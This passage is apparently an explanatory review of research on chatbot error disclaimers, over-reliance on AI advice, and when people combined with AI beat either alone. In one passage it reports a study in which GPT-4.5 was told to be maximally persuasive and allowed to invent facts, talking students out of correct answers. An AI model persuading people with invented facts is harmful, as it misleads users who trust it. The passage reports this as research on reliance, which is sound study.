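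The disclaimer may also have helped people judge their own answers. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence generally rose more after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one. But in the disclaimer group, those who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice (p = 0.04).

This disclaimer was longer than the line in ChatGPT and came at the end of every answer, so it may have been harder to overlook. But people had little way to follow its reminder to verify the information, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. They could only reread the argument, and rereading helps more with an argument about logic than with an estimate of jellybeans, which might explain why the disclaimer looked more useful on the LSAT.

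### From doubting an answer to checking it

Outside the laboratory, the notice is meant to get people to check another source. Blanchard and colleagues divided this into steps: suspecting that an answer is wrong, trying to check it, finding or missing the error, and deciding what to do. They were especially interested in chatbots that a company, hospital or university offers to the public, because people may assume that the organisation stands behind the answers.

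Their review covers 18 studies, few of which involved such a chatbot. Nearly all measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but by the reviewers' classification only two examined whether people became sceptical and only six whether they checked the answers. So when a notice fails, it is usually unclear at which step. People might not have noticed it, or they might have become suspicious but found checking too much trouble.

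The limited evidence available suggests that people can distrust AI in general and still believe specific false claims it makes. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's overall trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A chatbot's errors may mislead people even when they have had far more preparation than a one-line notice gives. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the doctors. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about the diagnosis. Every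 doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

Organisations may also post a notice to limit their liability. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it gives much protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

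### Users with neither a figure nor feedback

Most chatbot users do not know the assistant's error rate and often never learn whether a particular answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* studied people in a similar position. Participants saw no accuracy figure, but their instructions warned that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically.

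In the third of its four experiments, 420 students answered thirty questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. About half the students had a conversation with it, and the others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four of these questions, the assistant either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and others got no feedback.

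The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the student in conversation.

| The assistant's record on the first four questions | Persuaded with feedback | Persuaded without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

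With feedback, students learned whether their assistant was reliable. The 67% measures a failure, the share of students who gave up a right answer because a previously reliable assistant disagreed. Because students sensibly judged the assistant by its record, feedback protected them from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to the good one's first mistake.

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48% of students to give up an answer they had been almost sure of. The difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and the assistant persuaded about 90% of students, however often it had been wrong.

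The assistant's arguments apparently gave students some clue when its advice was wrong. During the first four conversations without feedback, 81% of the students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. But they did not carry their doubts over to the next question. In the earlier experiment, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, but followed both equally often.

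The researchers conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. If so, people who never see any will keep relying on the assistant about as much as they did at first. A notice that errors are possible cannot replace feedback, because good and bad assistants carry the same notice.

An accuracy figure might work better than a general notice. In the speed-dating experiments, people responded to stated accuracy before they had any feedback, though mainly when the figure was 90% or more. None of the experiments in this section gave chatbot users such a figure, so it is unknown whether they would still respond to it during a persuasive conversation. The assistant succeeded with 42% of students when they talked to it, compared with 17% when it only gave the hint.

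The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, and the students could not look anything up. The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. Ordinary users also get feedback on some tasks, for instance when code fails to run, though feedback on advice about diet, careers or investments may come years later or never.

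### Habituation and candour

One explanation for the notices' weak effect is habituation, meaning that people stop noticing a message they see repeatedly. Chatbot notices seem prone to this because they are the same after a good answer and a bad one. Software companies even supply ready-made wording, such as a Guidewire component for designers whose default text begins "AI can make mistakes."

Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer's effect might not last. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular user may see a notice thousands of times. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, copying increased during the session among people who had read the warning, which is consistent with the warning wearing off. But that warning appeared in the instructions, so people may have forgotten it, or they may have become tired. A proper test, which none of these experiments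 ran, would follow chatbot users for weeks and compare their first encounters with the notice to their later ones.

The other explanation is that people take the notice as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, calls this a transparency paradox. In Todkar's survey, 52 people rated short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence.

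The survey is suggestive at most. It measured only what people said about their trust, not whether they followed any advice. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. These ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version. Banners on the AI paragraphs averaged 3.11, practically the same as no disclaimer, so their low ratings are weak support for the signs of habituation that Todkar sees in them.

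Better evidence counts against the candour explanation. People in Bo and colleagues' disclaimer group found the advice less helpful than people who saw no disclaimer did, and they followed wrong advice less often. If candour had impressed them, they should have found the advice more helpful and followed wrong advice more often. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, also expects warnings to lower trust. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to make people less worried and increase use, though this is an opinion about motives, not a measurement. An accuracy figure may still reassure people even if a plain admission of error does not. Lai and Tan found that a figure did so when they claimed that their algorithm was right half the time.

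Habituation is the more plausible of the two, but a notice could have little effect without either, because most users presumably already know that chatbots make mistakes. The students in Kıyak and colleagues' study behaved as though they knew this, and most of Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants noticed the aid's errors themselves.

### More specific warnings

If people are used to the notice or already know what it says, making it larger is unlikely to help much. Bo and colleagues suggest working disclaimers into the conversation to make them less predictable, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Rarer warnings would be harder to ignore, and users could infer from their absence that an error is less likely.

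A warning can also describe where the AI tends to fail. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task, people who read such descriptions were better at catching the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues consider this targeted information more promising than general warnings, though they stress that there is little evidence so far. None of the studies they reviewed compared risky and less risky topics within the same experiment.

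OpenAI already publishes a rough description of this kind in *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, which says that invented answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or very specific, or when the answer depends on recent events. Users could apply this advice to a specific question, which they can't do with the line under the text box. But they would have to remember it at the right moment, and none of these experiments tested whether people do.

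Checking also has to be easy enough to be worth the trouble. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with links to sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Unlike a source, an explanation may make an answer feel complete without giving the reader somewhere to check it. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design guidance that uses Gemini's notice as an example, warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

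## Can disclosure make people more accurate than the algorithm alone?

Most people in these experiments who knew an algorithm's accuracy would have done better by copying its answers, whether they were judging hotel reviews, faces or defendants. In the game-show study, one group's final answers were more accurate than both its first answers and the AI's, but the difference could be due to chance.

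Clearer labels or more practice might narrow these gaps, but an overall accuracy figure, however it is worded, can only help people match the better judge, whether that is themselves or the algorithm. To do better than both, they have to know which pieces of advice to reject, and the figure is the same for every piece.

### Switching equally often to right and wrong advice

Let h be the accuracy of the person alone and a the accuracy of the algorithm alone. The algorithm's advice can change the person's answer only when the two disagree. The algorithm's lead, a − h, is the share of cases where only the algorithm is right minus the share where only the person is right.

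Suppose the person switches in a share s of disagreements, and does so equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. They gain a share s of the cases where only the algorithm was right, and lose the same share of the cases where only they were right. The net gain is therefore s times the algorithm's lead:

joint accuracy = h + s(a − h)

If s is 0, the person keeps every answer and joint accuracy equals h. If s is 1, they copy the algorithm and joint accuracy equals a. Any other value of s gives a joint accuracy between h and a, so it never exceeds the higher of the two. This holds for any number of answer options, and whether or not the person and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes.

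For the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the formula predicts a joint accuracy of 62.0%, and the actual figure was 61.6%.

### Refusing more wrong advice than right advice

To beat the algorithm, a person has to respond differently to right and wrong advice. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. Let d be the share of all cases on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the algorithm is right. Let s1 be how often the person switches when the algorithm is right, and s2 how often when it is wrong. Then:

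joint accuracy = h + d[q·s1 − (1 − q)·s2]

Copying the algorithm every time means that s1 and s2 are both 1, which gives a = h + d[q − (1 − q)]. Subtracting this from the joint accuracy leaves:

joint accuracy − a = d[(1 − q)(1 − s2) − q(1 − s1)]

The person therefore beats the algorithm only if they reject more wrong advice than right advice, meaning that (1 − q)(1 − s2) is greater than q(1 − s1).

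Suppose a person is right 60% of the time (h = 0.60) and an algorithm is right 70% of the time (a = 0.70). They disagree on 30% of cases (d = 0.30), and the algorithm is right in two-thirds of those (q = 2/3).

| What the person does on the 30 disagreements | Right advice accepted, of 20 | Wrong advice accepted, of 10 | Final answers right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 60 |
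| Switches half the time, whatever the advice | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Always switches | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 18 | 5 | 73 |
| Accepts only right advice | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A label that led this person to switch more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, could raise their score from 65 to 70 at most. The person who scores 73 still accepts half of the wrong advice but rejects very little of the right advice.

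To be more accurate than the algorithm alone in this example, the person must reject wrong advice at more than twice the rate they reject right advice, because right advice is twice as common when the two disagree. The required ratio rises with the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, it would be right in 36 of every 42 disagreements, and the person would have to reject wrong advice at more than six times the rate they reject right advice.

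To beat the algorithm in Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, people had to reject wrong predictions at nearly seven times the rate of right ones. The ratio was only 1.6 among people who saw the algorithm's true accuracy and 1.15 among those who saw no figure. The label may have made people slightly more selective, but each group saw only about 200 wrong predictions, so the difference could be due to chance.

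### The amount and the quality of reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish the amount of reliance (how often people follow the advice) from its quality (how well they choose which advice to follow). They imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70% accurate algorithm at random, and so are right on 50% of yes-or-no cases. One design change leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, but the 10% they reject is all correct. Both changes raise their accuracy to 60%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would think the two changes equally good, although for the amount of advice people followed, they chose as well as possible after the first change and as badly as possible after the second.

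How often people follow an algorithm also limits how accurate they can be, however good their judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone who follows a 90% accurate algorithm on fewer than 80% of cases can never beat it. They reject more than 20 pieces of advice in every 100, and at most 10 of those can be wrong, so they reject more correct advice than wrong advice. For Lai and Tan's 87% accurate algorithm, the minimum is 74%. People who weren't told its accuracy agreed with it on 64.4% of reviews, too few to beat it even with perfect judgement. Those who were told the true figure agreed on 79.6%, enough to make beating it possible, but they lacked the skill to do so.

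The quality of reliance is harder to measure than the amount. Schoeffer and colleagues score quality from 0 to 1, by where people's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for the amount of advice they followed. With a 70% accurate algorithm, however, someone who follows 30% of the advice at random scores 0.7 and someone who follows 70% at random scores 0.3, though neither can tell good advice from bad. Comparing s1 with s2 avoids this problem, because the two are equal for anyone who switches at random. The comparison requires a first answer, which Schoeffer and colleagues leave out of their calculations.

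### Using the figure as a threshold

Knowing an algorithm's overall accuracy is more useful to people who know how likely they are to be right on each case. They can keep their own answer when their confidence is higher than the algorithm's stated accuracy, and follow the algorithm when their confidence is lower.

Suppose someone judging 100 cases is 90% sure of their answer on 30 and can only guess on the other 70, with a 50% chance of being right. If their confidence is accurate, they would get 27 of the first group and 35 of the second right on their own, or 62 in total. An algorithm that is right 70% of the time on both groups would get 70. If the person keeps their 30 confident answers and copies the algorithm on the rest, they would get 27 + 49 = 76.

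In this case, the stated accuracy is useful because the person needs it to decide when to trust the algorithm over their own judgment. If the label falsely listed 95%, they would copy the algorithm every time and be right 70% of the time.

The rule works less well when the person and the algorithm tend to get the same cases wrong. If the algorithm were right on 85% of the cases the person was sure about, and still 70% accurate overall, it would be right on only about 64% of the rest. Combined accuracy would be 71.5%, only 1.5 points better than copying the algorithm every time.

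The students in Liang and colleagues' study did something like this when they asked for advice mostly on hard displays, and they were more accurate overall than their aid. But they could see which displays were hard. In many tasks people have only their feeling of confidence to go on, and that feeling can be misleading.

### People with a risk score and the score alone

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people can improve on a risk score. They built an algorithm from the records of 47,141 defendants released before trial in large American counties, using age, type of offence and criminal history. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. On Mechanical Turk, 554 people each read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. Only some of them saw the algorithm's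 estimate.

The researchers scored each estimate by subtracting from 1 the square of the gap between the estimate and what happened, and they paid people according to that score. A perfect estimate scored 1, and an estimate of 50% always scored 0.75. They also counted false positives, meaning defendants whose estimated risk was above 50% but for whom the predicted event did not happen.

| Who made the estimates | Average score | False positive rate |
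|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the algorithm's estimates helped people, but they still did worse than the algorithm: over their 25 defendants, 64% scored below it and only 24% beat it. Even with the estimates, people's scores were modest. About 30% of released defendants in the full data broke the terms of release. If the rate was similar in the experiment, answering 30% for every defendant would have earned about 0.79.

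On average, people's estimates moved 61% of the way to the algorithm's, and their scores rose by 59% of the possible improvement. The first formula predicts roughly this result for people who relied on the algorithm 60% of the time without choosing when. We might even expect them to have done slightly better, because blending two estimates on a sliding scale partly cancels their errors when one is too high and the other too low.

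People who reported more confidence in their estimates scored lower. People's ratings of the algorithm were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Of the 156 people who explained how they had used the algorithm, the ten who said they followed it completely had the highest average score, 0.81.

People often departed from the algorithm for poor reasons. They tended to raise its estimate for defendants who were young, had a violent charge or had a long record, all factors the algorithm already used. Partly for this reason, they raised the estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Overriding the algorithm selectively helps only if people have relevant information that it doesn't use.

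Green and Chen varied whether people saw the score but did not vary whether they knew its accuracy. A label stating that accuracy might have made people follow the score more and brought them closer to 0.807, but it would not have stopped them from counting a defendant's record twice when they departed from the score.

### What 106 experiments found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked at whether this result is typical. They combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, people made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Their measure, Hedges' g, is in standard deviations, like Cohen's d; 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

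| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The better of the two, AI's confidence displayed | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
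| The better of the two, AI's confidence not displayed | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

On average, people using AI were more accurate than they were alone, but less accurate than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. People who were more accurate than the AI improved further with its help, but people who were less accurate than the AI did worse with it than the AI did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Switching to the AI's answers at random could not have raised the second group above 81%, so they must have accepted mostly good advice.

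The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible reason is that people tend to keep their own answers. This does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI, because they need it only for occasional corrections, but when the AI is more accurate, it leads them to reject a lot of good advice.

Displaying the AI's confidence made no statistically significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give confidence displays less attention. A modest benefit is still possible, since the average loss was smaller in experiments that displayed confidence and the intervals overlap widely. But the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for or against a benefit. The analysis did not separate experiments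 by whether people knew the AI's overall accuracy, so it can't show directly what an accuracy label does.

Newer AI has not changed the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. In October 2026 their collection covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers' own final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier review is reassuring. The paper does not list displayed confidence among the features that made a difference.

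Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people may use advice better when they learn the right answers as they go along. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions with this feedback. The average effect size for people working with AI, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The researchers' statistical model estimated the difference at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice.

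This fits the algebra, because feedback on each case lets people learn where the algorithm fails as well as how often. But no experiment in the collection varied only the feedback, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback can also backfire, as it did in the chatbot experiment when a reliable assistant made its first mistake.

### Confidence in each piece of advice

A confidence score for each case can help people decide when to follow the algorithm, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time overall, and its confidence scores correctly split the cases into two halves, one where it is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 50% of the time. A person who is right 60% of the time on both halves could follow the algorithm on the first and ignore it on the second. They would get 45 + 30 = 75 cases right in 100, more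 than either would alone, without having to judge how likely each of their own answers was to be right.

People have sometimes been more accurate than an aid that showed its confidence. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. Each person used one of three aids, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. The aid shaded each category on a grid, with darker green for higher confidence. People sorted 192 pictures with the aid and 64 without it, and they learned the right answer after each one.

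People were more accurate with each of the three aids than without it. With the weakest aid, they were also more accurate than the aid alone. They came close to the upper limit, the accuracy they would have reached if they had been right whenever either their own answer or the aid's was right.

The researchers offer three reasons: everyone is an expert at recognising ordinary objects, people had to rate their own confidence for every picture, and they learned from feedback how good the aid was. Another likely reason is that people could check the suggestions against the picture, as they could with Vicente and Matute's tissue samples. Someone who can't make out a blurred shape may recognise it once the word "oven" is highlighted, and can usually tell when a suggestion such as "bear" is wrong.

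This experiment had no version without confidence scores, so it cannot show whether they helped. The same researchers tested that in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, with 135 people and the same three levels of aid. This time people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. One version showed the shaded grid, and the other highlighted only the aid's top choice, always in the same shade of green.

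| Aid | Effect of the confidence display on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| About as accurate | 41% higher | No significant effect |
| More accurate than people | 30% lower | 14% higher |

The display therefore made people with the best aid modestly more accurate and people with the worst aid modestly less accurate. If 75% of final answers were right without the display, the odds ratios correspond to about 77% right with it for the best aid and 70% for the worst.

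With the best aid, people switched less and were right more often, which suggests that the display helped them judge when to rely on the aid. With the worst aid, they switched more and were right less often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst aid's confidence scores misled people because they matched its real accuracy least well.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The shaded grid often showed several candidate answers, so people who saw it had more suggestions as well as more information about confidence. The six groups also had only 20 to 24 people each, and each person gave 192 answers. The analysis appears to treat these answers as independent, which would make the effects look more certain than they are.

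### When the confidence is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied misleading confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and an AI gave its own answer with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, varying by up to 15 points from photo to photo.

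In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos with the AI but got no feedback. In the second, another 126 learned whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback after each practice photo and saw the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. People in both experiments then took a test on 30 more photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption of advice, no support | Gain in accuracy, no support | Adoption of advice, with support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
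|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without support, people trusted the AI's confidence scores. Only about a quarter of those with a misleading AI noticed the problem. They followed the underconfident AI's advice too rarely and the overconfident AI's advice too often, and they gained much less than people whose AI was well calibrated.

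With the support, about three-quarters of people recognised that the AI's confidence was too high or too low, but they gained hardly any more accuracy from its advice. People who learned that their AI was overconfident adopted its advice much less often, even less than people with the well-calibrated AI. They accepted less wrong advice but also refused more right advice. They had lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, although its predictions were as accurate as those of the other participants' AIs.

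One cause may be the warning's example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too much. People can also know that a score is too high without knowing what it should be, though these people had seen the AI's actual accuracy in practice.

People in all three groups may still have beaten the AI. Without help, people were right on 65.1% of the photographs. If their first answers in the experiment were just as accurate, their final answers were right about 77% of the time with the well-calibrated AI and about 72% with the other two, compared with 70% for the AI alone. Switching to the AI's answer at random could have raised people's accuracy by at most five points. A plausible explanation is that people kept their answer when they recognised a street or building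 and took the advice when they were guessing, which is the threshold rule.

If so, the experiment is also relevant to overall labels. Li and colleagues call an AI well calibrated if its average confidence matches its average accuracy, and an AI that displayed "70%" beside every photo would also have met this definition. Part of what they varied was therefore very similar to an accuracy label that was either true or false, and people did best with the true one. This somewhat supports the idea that a true figure helps people who have a sense of when they are right. But the estimate depends on how accurate the first answers were, and the scores varied between photos, so a constant label might not work as well.

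### Withholding some of the advice

A designer can also have the AI give no advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. In the example of 30 disagreements, suppose the AI withholds its advice on eight of the ten where it is wrong, and also on five of the 20 where it is right. Someone who follows all the advice they receive would gain 15 right answers and lose 2, for a total of 73. They would be more accurate than the original algorithm even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

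This works only if people still take the advice that remains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debt. One group read that the AI advised on every decision. The other read that it advised only when its input would be useful. For this second group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people changed their answer to the AI's.

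The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the quarter or so who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38% with constant advice and 53% with selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 73% with constant advice and 68% with selective advice. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but they nearly cancel out when averaged over all participants.

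Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who feel expert find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own view, so they welcome a break. Another possibility is that confident people became less willing to listen after being corrected for no reason. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group was advised to choose a different option, even if their first choice was equally good.

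The experiment did not test whether abstention makes advice better, because the researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, and all the advice was sound. Each question also had two good answers, so a person could accept the advice without becoming more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that selective advice made the self-rated experts more accurate, but this needs a separate test. A real system would have to identify its likely mistakes in advance, which the overconfident models in other experiments could not do.

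A more complete version of this idea is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI learned to classify images and to predict how well people would classify the same ones. It classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to a person. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Nobody had to decide whether to accept advice, so nobody could override a good prediction out of misplaced confidence.

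Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few for a reliable average. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to the stronger partner, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. Dividing the work did not help in one of the three earlier experiments, in which people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.
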